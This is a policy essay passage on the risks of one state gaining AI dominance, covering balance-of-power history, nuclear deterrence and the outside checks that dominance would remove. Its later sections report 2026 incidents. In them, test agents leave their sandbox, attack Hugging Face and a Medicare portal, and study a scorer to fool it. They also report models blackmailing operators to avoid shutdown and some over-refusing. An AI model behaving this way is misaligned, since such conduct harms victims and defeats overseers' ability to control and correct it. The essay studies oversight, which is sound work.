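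This one case can't show that preventive war is unlikely, though. Peace would have been the expected outcome if the risk had been 1 percent, and not very surprising if it had been 40 percent. The practical reason for restraint may not apply to AI, either. The United States held back partly because its bombs were too few and too weak to guarantee victory, so it had a lead and a monopoly but not a decisive strategic advantage. A state with an ASI that could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself would have only the moral reason to hold back. The bomb also could not improve its own design, an ability that matters a great deal for AI, so four years of monopoly did not turn into decades of progress.

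The American nuclear monopoly is even weaker evidence of whether a state that is behind would attack to prevent a monopoly. The Soviet Union learned the bomb's full power only after the weapon existed, at about the same time as everyone else, and had almost no means of striking the American mainland. China today can follow much of the AI race in the news, and it could hit American data centers with conventional or nuclear missiles.

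## Judging whether resistance ends once one power is dominant

If one state won a decisive advantage in AI, the rival governments it had beaten would still exist. The danger from their resistance would end with the race if they gave up, but if they kept resisting, their best remaining weapons might be the most destructive ones. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how weaker states respond to a much stronger one, and their main theories predict different responses to a state that is already far ahead.

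### Power and threat

Kenneth Waltz gave balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form in 1979. He argued that each state has to look after its own survival because no government stands above the states to protect them. A state strong enough to conquer the others endangers them whatever it intends, because its intentions may change. The others respond by building up their own forces (internal balancing) or allying with each other (external balancing), and they copy the leader's weapons and methods. "In international politics, success leads to failure," Waltz wrote, as quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). Bandwagoning for profit is the opposite of balancing, in that a state joins the stronger side for a share of the gains.

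Stephen Walt revised the theory in 1987, arguing that states balance against threats and that power is only one part of a threat. The other parts are how close the strong state is, how well suited its forces are to attack, and how aggressive it seems. This explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though the United States was richer and stronger than the Soviet Union, because the Soviet army was closer.

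Waltz's theory predicts that other states will oppose a state that is already far ahead, however well it behaves. Walt's predicts that they will oppose such a state strongly if it is an aggressive neighbor, but only a little if it is distant and restrained. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth predicted, in Stuenkel's (2015) summary, that once the concentration of power passes a certain threshold, the constraints that other states normally place on the leader largely stop working and neither theory applies.

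Simple arithmetic shows why resistance might end past a certain threshold. If the leader has 40 percent of the world's military strength, the other states can outmatch it by combining, unless states with more than a third of their combined strength stay out. If the leader has 60 percent, even a coalition of all the others is too weak, and no government gains by being the first to join.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 tested these predictions. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, recounts that Waltz expected new great powers to emerge soon and restore the balance, while Wohlforth argued in 1999 that no state would be able to challenge the United States for many decades. No alliance of great powers formed against Washington in the years that followed, which counts against Waltz's prediction. But Christopher Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), warned American leaders of a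 "seemingly ironclad rule" that other great powers always combine against hegemons and defeat them. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, allows that Waltz's school may have been right about the return of great-power politics.

China did become a serious rival to the United States, mainly by growing richer and arming itself rather than by gaining allies, but this took decades. A state whose AI was designing its own successors could gain an insurmountable lead in much less time. Even if Waltz is right that other states eventually balance against a dominant power, they may do so too slowly to prevent this.

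### Why coalitions against a leader often fail

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Little and seven colleagues, including Daniel Deudney, wrote eight case studies of balancing and its failure in other systems, covering more than 2,000 years. The cases include Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the warring states of ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

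In *The Balance of Power in World History*, a book from the same project, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) explain that they tested whether states tried to check a potential hegemon and whether the system stayed balanced. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to stop the strongest state, so a king who allied with Assyria against a hated neighbor counted as joining Assyria. They also compared the case studies with a larger dataset of how many decades each system spent under one, two or several leading powers.

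The researchers found that their cases ended in hegemony "over and over again", and concluded that this record does not fit any theory predicting a general tendency toward balance. Several problems kept coalitions from forming in time. Every threatened state benefits if somebody stops the aggressor, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Governments are often unsure which of several ambitious states is the real danger, and may help a new conqueror while trying to contain an old one. The aggressor can also buy off some opponents while it fights the rest. The Chinese state of Qin combined force with such divide-and-conquer diplomacy and had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE.

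The result may depend partly on how Kaufman and colleagues defined domination. They classify a system as hierarchical if one state controls most of it, even if strong neighbors remain outside, as Parthia remained outside the Roman Empire. A stricter definition would produce fewer cases of hegemony. Choosing Assyria, Rome and Qin as case studies also risks favoring empires that are famous because they won, though the larger dataset reduces that risk.

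Resistance to Assyria and Qin also continued after their conquests. Babylonia repeatedly rebelled against Assyria, and in 612 BCE the Babylonians and the Medes destroyed the Assyrian capital, Nineveh. Qin's empire lasted about fifteen years before revolts brought it down. These cases suggest that resistance after conquest comes mostly from subjects and succeeds when the ruler is weak or divided.

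AI could make such recoveries harder. The arrival of new powers from Europe's edges, above all Russia and the United States, helped restore the balance there, but no outside powers would remain if one power dominated the whole world. Past empires' control also weakened with distance, because they needed loyal officials and soldiers in every province. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that better transport and communications reduced this problem. AI systems that could govern, police and fight without many human helpers would reduce it much further.

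### Armies, navies and AI

Other states respond to the kind of power a leader has as well as the amount. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied five centuries of great-power alliances, comparing responses to Europe's leading land power with responses to the leading sea power in the wider world. If concentrated power always provoked opposition, coalitions against the leader should have grown with its share of power in both settings.

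They found frequent balancing in Europe but much less at sea. Coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller when sea power was more concentrated, and great powers joined more and larger alliances with the leader than against it. Even on land, great powers systematically opposed states that came close to hegemony in Europe but not weaker leading land powers, as Levy and Thompson (2007) had reported earlier in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*.

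Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a border, seize land and replace a government. A navy mostly protects trade and is less able to occupy another great power. Britain's fleet, for example, could hurt Germany badly but could not occupy Berlin. The leading sea power also often provides things that others want, such as open markets and help against a dangerous neighbor.

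An AI leader might resemble either a sea power or a land power. If other countries mainly saw cheap medicines, useful software and protection from their local enemies, many would probably ally with it, as they did with Britain and the United States. Those alliances are good evidence that a dominant power need not face a hostile world. But other states could tolerate the leading sea powers partly because those powers were unable to conquer them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could conquer even countries it didn't border, so its friendly behavior would reassure only governments that expected it to last.

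The study also counts alliances, which are public and require partners. A government that thinks an alliance would be hopeless or provocative can still arm itself, secretly if necessary.

### Weapons of last resort

Nuclear weapons allow a state to ruin an enemy it cannot defeat. Monteiro accounts for this when he classifies states after the Cold War. The United States was the only great power, but eight other countries could deter it: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and Britain. He reserves the term "hegemon" for a state that can control the foreign policy of all the others, which the United States never could.

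This suggests another reason nobody formed an alliance against the United States after 1991. Russia and China already had weapons that protected them from conquest, so they could safely wait. A state that used AI to neutralize those weapons would remove the protection that may have made American superiority tolerable. Three cases show how governments have tried to keep or acquire such protection.

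In 1985, the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. The leadership could activate it in a crisis. If the system then lost contact with the high command while sensors were detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

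Former Soviet officers have confirmed in interviews that they built Perimeter out of fear of a strike on the leadership. Design work began in 1974, so the Pershing II missiles that the United States placed in West Germany from late 1983 can at most have made the project more urgent. Some Western accounts nevertheless infer that Perimeter was a response to these missiles, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Perimeter, said it was also meant to let leaders who trusted it wait to see whether a warning was false instead of launching at once. It might therefore have made a crisis safer, but it could not deter an attack because Moscow kept it secret.

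North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, and its government has openly given a motive. After the country's fourth test, in January 2016, the state news agency wrote that Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya had met their ends after giving up their nuclear programs. A 2022 law orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces, an idea much like the one behind Perimeter.

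Such statements show what the North Korean government wants its enemies to believe, and it may have had other reasons for building the bomb. The reactor that produced its plutonium began operating in 1986, when the Soviet Union still existed and Gaddafi was safely in power. The regime's fear of overthrow is well documented, but it explains why the regime kept the bomb better than why it began working on one. Analysts have suggested that it also wanted prestige at home, aid in exchange for concessions, and a way to pressure South Korea.

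China's motives are harder to establish. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024. In 2021 researchers using satellite images found three large fields of new missile silos in the country's north and west. Beijing has not explained the expansion. It says it keeps its forces at the minimum needed for national security and will never use nuclear weapons first. It has also long complained that American missile defenses upset the strategic balance.

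Many analysts infer that China fears losing its ability to retaliate, because an American first strike might destroy most of a small arsenal and missile defenses might stop the rest. Others think Beijing wants more freedom to use conventional force over Taiwan, or believes that a large arsenal will make the United States accept China's rise. The number of silos fits all three explanations. If the first is correct, China built hundreds of extra warheads in response to the mere prospect of a technology that could disarm it.

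One power's superiority doesn't generally drive weaker states to build weapons of last resort. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Germany, Japan and South Korea have relied on the leading power's protection instead. But a few exceptions may be enough for a catastrophe, and they are likely to be the governments that most fear the dominant power.

### Disarm, deter, buy off or watch

A country that became dominant through AI would have to deal with these weapons. If it already had nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do, it would initially face eight other nuclear-armed states, some of them perhaps allies. Biological weapons require much less industry, so more countries could make them, and it would be harder to know which ones.

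The dominant power could disarm the others by force, but it would have to find almost all of their weapons before it struck. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers, and the official American survey of the air war found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but a nuclear power hides its weapons more carefully than Iraq did. Preparing to disarm a rival might also be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to use them first.

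The dominant power could leave its rivals' nuclear weapons in place and deter their use, as the United States has done with Russia. It would then be less than fully dominant, and the risk of accidents would continue. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the warning reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Relations with Washington were unusually good at the time. If Moscow feared a dominant power, a similar false alarm might lead to a nuclear launch.

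Buying the weapons would be the gentlest course, and it has worked. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as it came to feel less threatened and prepared to end white rule. Other governments would find later cases less encouraging. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for a 1994 promise from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned its nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. A dominant power would find it especially hard to make a believable offer, because nothing could force it to keep its word once the other side had disarmed. It might solve this by giving other states real control over part of its AI or its forces, but then it would no longer dominate them.

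Finally, the dominant power could watch every laboratory and military base. The Soviet biological weapons program shows how much observers can miss. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning such weapons in 1975, then ran a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people, partly behind the front of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. AI could examine far more images, purchases and messages than human analysts can, but pathogens grow in equipment that also makes vaccines. Close enough surveillance would require access to factories, hospitals and private communications around the world, and some governments might fight to prevent that access.

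Trying to disarm everyone adds risk mostly at the moment one power becomes dominant, while deterrence and surveillance add a smaller risk in each year of its rule. Suppose forcible disarmament has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and living with the weapons has a 0.2 percent chance each year. Assuming successful disarmament removes all later danger from these weapons, it is the safer course only if the dominant power expects to rule for more than about 53 years. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the threshold falls to about ten and a half years. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a patient government with a low opinion of its rivals' safety procedures could persuade itself to strike first.

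The number of nuclear-armed states also matters. If the dominant power deals with eight separately and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of going catastrophically wrong, the combined risk is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 percent. This figure is probably too high for the present group, since some of the eight are friendly to each likely leader and the smaller arsenals might not cause deaths on the scale of a great-power nuclear war. But an attack on one would alarm the rest, so the attempts would not be independent.

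### Could superior technology make resistance futile?

Someone who favors dominance could reply that a sufficiently advanced power would never face this choice. If its AI could make every enemy weapon useless, other governments would see that resistance was pointless and submit. Kaufman and colleagues offer some historical support for this reply, noting that states facing overwhelming force may accept a mild form of hegemony rather than risk annihilation. James Fearon may also be too confident that countermeasures would protect nuclear deterrents against machines much more intelligent than the people designing the countermeasures.

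But resistance would be futile only if the dominant power could stop missiles, find hidden weapons and contain diseases at the same time. Missile defense is the easiest of these to quantify. If a rival launches 600 warheads and the defense stops 99 percent, six get through. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all of them, the defense could miss only about one warhead in 12,000. If a first strike had already destroyed nine-tenths of the arsenal, a defense that stopped 99 percent of warheads would still have a 45 percent chance of letting through at least one of the remaining 60. These figures assume that each interception succeeds or fails independently, but a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all. Through 2023, the American system for stopping intercontinental missiles had succeeded in only a little over half of its intercept tests.

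A missile defense that lets a few warheads through might still prevent a catastrophe in the sense used here. Six warheads could kill millions of people, but far fewer than a full nuclear war between great powers would. A ruler willing to accept such losses could therefore disarm its rivals while relying on a defense that a more careful government would consider inadequate. So technology that lowers the expected death toll of a war may also make war more likely.

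Missile defense would not stop a bomb in a shipping container, so the dominant power would need surveillance good enough to find hidden warheads and materials anywhere. The surveillance system would also have to resist tampering by people in the monitored countries, who would know local conditions better than its operators and would have years to practice.

Biological defense would probably be the hardest to complete, because a single release of a contagious pathogen can be enough to cause a catastrophe. It would require sensors that detect an unfamiliar pathogen early, ways to clean indoor air, protective equipment for essential workers, and vaccines or drugs within days or weeks. AI might help with all of these. But a dominant power could secure its rule by protecting only its own citizens, leaving the rest of the world exposed.

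Even if all three systems eventually worked, they would take time to build. Rivals could watch factories produce interceptors and satellites go into orbit, and would know their weapons were losing value every month. A power that already had overwhelming force could try to shorten this period by disarming its rivals before its defenses were ready, and a very rapid advance in AI might shorten it to weeks. A shorter period would give rivals less time to react, but it would also leave less time to test the defenses.

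Even the finished systems would carry risks. Only AI could run global surveillance and missile defense fast enough, so the dominant power would give its most capable machines knowledge of every weapon and the means to disable every army. An alignment error in those machines could be worse than anything a defeated rival might do. The power would also have to convince its enemies that resistance was hopeless. Demonstrating the systems publicly would help enemies look for weaknesses, but keeping them secret might lead a frightened government to fire missiles, wrongly believing they would get through.

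## Listing the outside checks that dominance would remove

An alignment error in a dominant power's AI would do less harm if somebody outside the project noticed it early and could get it fixed. Today that might be a competing laboratory, an independent evaluator, a government institute, a company whose computers the AI broke into, a foreign parliament or a newspaper. A reader can work out which of them would still be useful under dominance in four steps:

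1. List everyone outside the developer who has found, published or stopped an error, or who plausibly could.
2. For each of them, ask separately whether they can find an error, publish it, and make the developer respond.
3. Ask what each ability depends on. It may be access that the developer grants, a law that the developer's government could change, or a resource that neither of them controls.
4. Imagine that one state has become dominant, and cross out every ability that depends on something the state now controls.

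Strictly speaking, an outside check doesn't need permission from whoever it checks. An evaluator who works in a company's offices at its invitation may be skilled and honest, but the company can withdraw access. The table sorts the checks provisionally, and the cases from 2025 and 2026 help test that sorting.

| Outsider | What they can do today | What this depends on | Under dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
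| Organizations that an AI harms | Notice damage and publish it | Their own records and staff | Mostly survive |
| The press | Publish leaks, compare accounts | Sources, and laws that protect publication | Survives where the dominant power tolerates it |
| Independent evaluators | Examine models and internal records | An invitation from the developer | Need permission |
| State institutes in allied countries | Test models | Access from developers, for unreleased models | Need permission |
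| Competitors in the same country | Test each other's released models | Terms of use, and a government that allows several laboratories | Need permission |
| Laboratories in rival countries | Study released models, build tools of their own | Their own chips and engineers | Need independent power |
| Foreign governments | Demand evidence, fine companies, withhold supplies | Being able to bear retaliation | Need independent power |

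### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

| Date | Who noticed, and who told whom |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
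| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After another alarm, staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down. Testing resumes on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which soon detects the intrusion. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public, having also informed law enforcement. |
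| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are safe. |
| July 19 | A new alarm alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own systems. Nobody connects it with Hugging Face. |
| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learns that it already has. The two companies realize they are investigating the same incident. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

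OpenAI had three chances to catch the problem before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face had none of OpenAI's records, but it noticed the attack within days because the damage was on its own machines.

Hugging Face could not tell whose AI was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving internally, but not that they had attacked anyone else. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison called the way OpenAI found out his favorite detail of the case. OpenAI might have identified its agents as the attackers alone, since it had already found Hugging Face credentials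 among files they had stored. But Hugging Face's evidence made the identification quick and hard to dispute.

Hugging Face also needed an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. A company in the United States therefore used a Chinese AI to investigate the behavior of an American one. An American open model might have worked as well, and commercial providers could exempt verified investigators from their filters. Still, this is the best evidence in the case that a rival country's AI industry can serve as a check, even unintentionally.

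OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack a day after discovering the link, without a regulator forcing it to. By then Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack and had OpenAI's hostname in its evidence, so OpenAI probably could not have hidden its part for long.

### What the August investigators were allowed to see

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. The outsiders were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

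Wijk and colleagues also interpreted the agents' motive differently from OpenAI. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to cheat on the test by finding the solutions. The outside researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for alignment because an AI that studies how people judge it is harder to supervise than one that copies answers. Without the outside researchers, readers would have had only OpenAI's interpretation.

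OpenAI limited the visiting team's inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the team reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives July 7 as the starting date. The investigators could answer seven agreed questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behavior, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what the agents did when they later broke into OpenAI's own systems. The team could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

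The team spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. The records were far too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They admit that they could not rule out that the model had deceived them, and they noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

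Wijk and colleagues acknowledge their dependence on OpenAI. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, thank OpenAI for its openness, and state that it removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what they mark in the text.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* at the forum LessWrong argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. The commenter praised the investigators but wanted a neutral body to have, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American plane crashes. METR itself had asked for more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,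 METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it called for independent researchers to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes would work, and acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began earlier but came to light later. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the break-in, by emailing a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese informed the public in late September.

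Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6 and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If many of them were as unaware as the agency that runs Medicare, victims are a weaker check than the Hugging Face case suggests. Victims tend to notice attacks that do damage or leave obvious traces, and an agent that quietly reads some statistics may do neither.

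The two cases are connected, however, because Hugging Face's trouble prompted OpenAI to search the old records in which it found the Medicare breach. One alert victim can expose errors that harmed many others if the developer is willing to pay for a search. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data.

Australia had little power to compel answers to its questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Anthropic testified that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia, and the committee had to rely on that testimony. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon described OpenAI's earlier practice as an attempt to find "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions".

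Public embarrassment had some effect without a new law. OpenAI began to monitor its training runs in real time. When its agents broke into a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, the company told the state within 48 hours.

Australia now plans to rely less on companies' goodwill. On November 10 Albanese announced mandatory reporting and a safety regulator able to impose significant penalties, under a bill due next year, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both companies had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. The plan may change before it becomes law. The government's own review asks it to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*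 (2026), but the review sets no rule or starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### A government institute as tester

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests did things the institute had not authorized, and it published an incident report (INC-2026-07-28-01). The institute was the first to notice because it was running the agents, so it didn't need a tip from a victim or a developer.

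Rendall and colleagues cite the report, along with the two on Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward. Wijk and colleagues link to it when they mention that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. An institute that tests models from several developers can discover a shared fault that each company may think is limited to its own models.

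The British institute has little power to act on such a discovery. It can buy access to released models but relies on voluntary agreements with the companies for unreleased ones. It cannot order a developer to retrain or withdraw a model. The system that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so ordinary testing before release would not have covered it.

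### When competitors test each other

Competitors have more of the skills needed to check an AI developer's models than almost anyone else. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

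Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and efforts to undermine oversight. In its simulations, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help users with dangerous requests. All the models except o3 tended to flatter users to some degree. Every model, including Anthropic's, at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down when given a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

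OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at following the right instructions when a developer's orders conflicted with a user's, but they were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, so they made few false statements but were less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

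These findings show that a competitor can find real faults and will publish some that reflect badly on itself. But each company tested only models the other had already released, and neither could inspect how the other had trained them. The same exercise in the spring of 2026 would have missed the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

It doesn't appear to have become a regular practice, either. After the July attack, OpenAI brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike, and described no comparable role for a competitor. A company can also easily withdraw access. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude, alleging that OpenAI had breached its terms, but said it would still allow safety testing.

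### Fewer people in a position to notice

All these checks require somebody outside to know that the system exists. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead writer of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a company that has automated much of its own research to be tempted to keep its best systems secret. The few people who knew about them would then have to decide whether they were safe, under pressure to move fast and without criticism from the wider scientific community. Secrecy would also give those few people a great deal of power over everybody else.

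If each qualified person who sees the evidence has a 2 percent chance of spotting a particular flaw, ten people have an 18 percent chance of finding it, while 200 have a 98 percent chance. This assumes that they make independent judgments, but researchers who share the same training and methods may also share blind spots. Insiders would know the system well, so each might have a better chance than an outsider. But for ten insiders to match the 200, each would need about a 33 percent chance, nearly 17 times as high.

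Somebody might leak the evidence. In *AI 2027*, the public learns that the leading company's AI is misaligned when a whistleblower gives a memo to the *New York Times*. The scenario is fictional, but it shows how fragile this check would be, since it depends on one employee's courage. In a 2024 article for *Time*, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball asked companies to protect staff who raise concerns and to disclose what their systems can do, what goals they are training the systems to have, and why they consider them safe.

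Someone who favors dominance could answer that competition is the main reason for secrecy. A company in a race hides its methods from competitors, and a government hides them from foreign spies. A dominant power with no close rival could be more open. But it would stay dominant only while others couldn't catch up, so it would be least willing to publish the details of its most capable systems. It could safely release less sensitive information, such as test results, but outsiders would have to trust that the tests were conducted honestly.

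### Evaluators and auditors by invitation

Developers could let more outsiders in without publishing everything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let evaluators from other organizations work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's team arrived more than two weeks after the attack. Evaluators already working inside might have seen the alarms of June and early July as they happened.

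Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

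Both promises could help find errors, but neither creates an outside check in the strict sense, because the company chooses whom to admit and can change its mind. An embedded evaluator would be more independent if a contract or law guaranteed access to unreleased models, the right to publish without the company's approval, and a fixed term that the company could not shorten. Even these guarantees would be weaker if the government that enforced them also owned the AI. If the United States dominated AI, for example, the White House would be supervising a source of its own power.

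### Would American dominance leave the checks standing?

A defender of American dominance could find this record reassuring, because no Chinese laboratory or official found any of these errors. Hugging Face, METR, Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic are all based in the United States, and Britain and Australia are American allies. If the United States became dominant and changed nothing else, the same people could keep finding the same kinds of errors.

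This is largely right for victims. Companies would still keep records of what happened on their own computers, and Hugging Face published without asking anyone's permission. Its position would be weaker if the AI belonged to the government, because the police would be working for the AI's owner and officials could classify the incident. Hugging Face might also have no Chinese model to help with the analysis, although copies already downloaded would keep working.

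METR's investigation would be much easier to lose. OpenAI sells products to the public, so after an embarrassing incident it had commercial reasons to invite respected outsiders. A military AI program would have fewer such reasons and could refuse on national security grounds. A dominant United States could still invite METR in, but officials could reverse that decision at any time.

Australia got an apology, faster notification and a senior executive in Sydney partly because AI companies, including OpenAI, want it to relax its copyright laws so that they can train models there. Australian security agencies see local training as a way to gain "access and influence" over leading systems. A dominant government would depend much less on Australian law or customers, and Australia would depend on that government for its defense. An ally in this position could still complain, but it would have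 to consider what it might lose by complaining.

The British institute has a similar problem, since its access to unreleased models depends on companies that the American government could tell to stop cooperating. The government might let the tests continue because it valued the results, but it would be less likely to welcome a public report that its most important military system was misaligned.

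If the dominant power had several private AI companies, they could continue to test and check one another. If it instead ran a single national project, like the one Congress's advisers recommended in 2024, that project would have no competitor inside the country and, because of the country's dominance, no equally capable one abroad.

The defender is right that losing China as a rival would remove few of the people who have found errors so far. It would do more to weaken the ability to make somebody act on those errors. The defender's case also applies only to the United States. A dominant China would start with a press under party control and far less room for evaluators to criticize the state's own projects.

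### Making a dominant power act on a finding

Finding a flaw is of little use if the people who run the system ignore it. In the example above, 200 outsiders had a 98 percent chance of spotting a flaw. If the dominant power acted on only one in ten of their warnings, the chance of the flaw being fixed would fall to about 10 percent. With ten insiders, the chance would be 18 percent if the leadership always acted on their warnings. A dominant power could therefore allow a lot of outside research without becoming any safer.

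Courts, elections and dissent inside the country might force the dominant power to respond, but people abroad would have no control over them. Foreign governments can apply pressure mainly through law, trade and force. The European Union has the most developed legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But the act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, as well as research on models before they reach the market. These exemptions would cover many of the systems that matter most under dominance, and enforcing even a valid fine would require the cooperation of a government powerful enough to refuse.

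Suppliers could refuse to sell to a reckless AI program. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in theory slow such a program down. But the United States already has considerable influence over ASML's exports, partly because the machines contain American technology, and a state with a large lead in AI might learn to build its own machines. Among states that might use force, those able to sabotage the program or credibly threaten retaliation would have the most leverage, but a dominant power by definition faces no such states.

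Australia and New Zealand had a similar experience in the 1970s, when France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Both countries measured the fallout, publicized it and took France to the International Court of Justice. In June 1973 the court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while it considered the case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and kept testing in the atmosphere that summer and the next. It then moved its tests underground and continued them in the Pacific until 1996. Outside pressure probably influenced the move, but France decided when to make it, even though it was far from dominating the world.

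## Testing whether several AI powers would catch one another's errors

Having several independent AI powers improves safety only if they catch enough of one another's mistakes to make up for the mistakes they add. That depends on how much their blind spots differ and on what the others can do after one fails.

### What a second and third reviewer add

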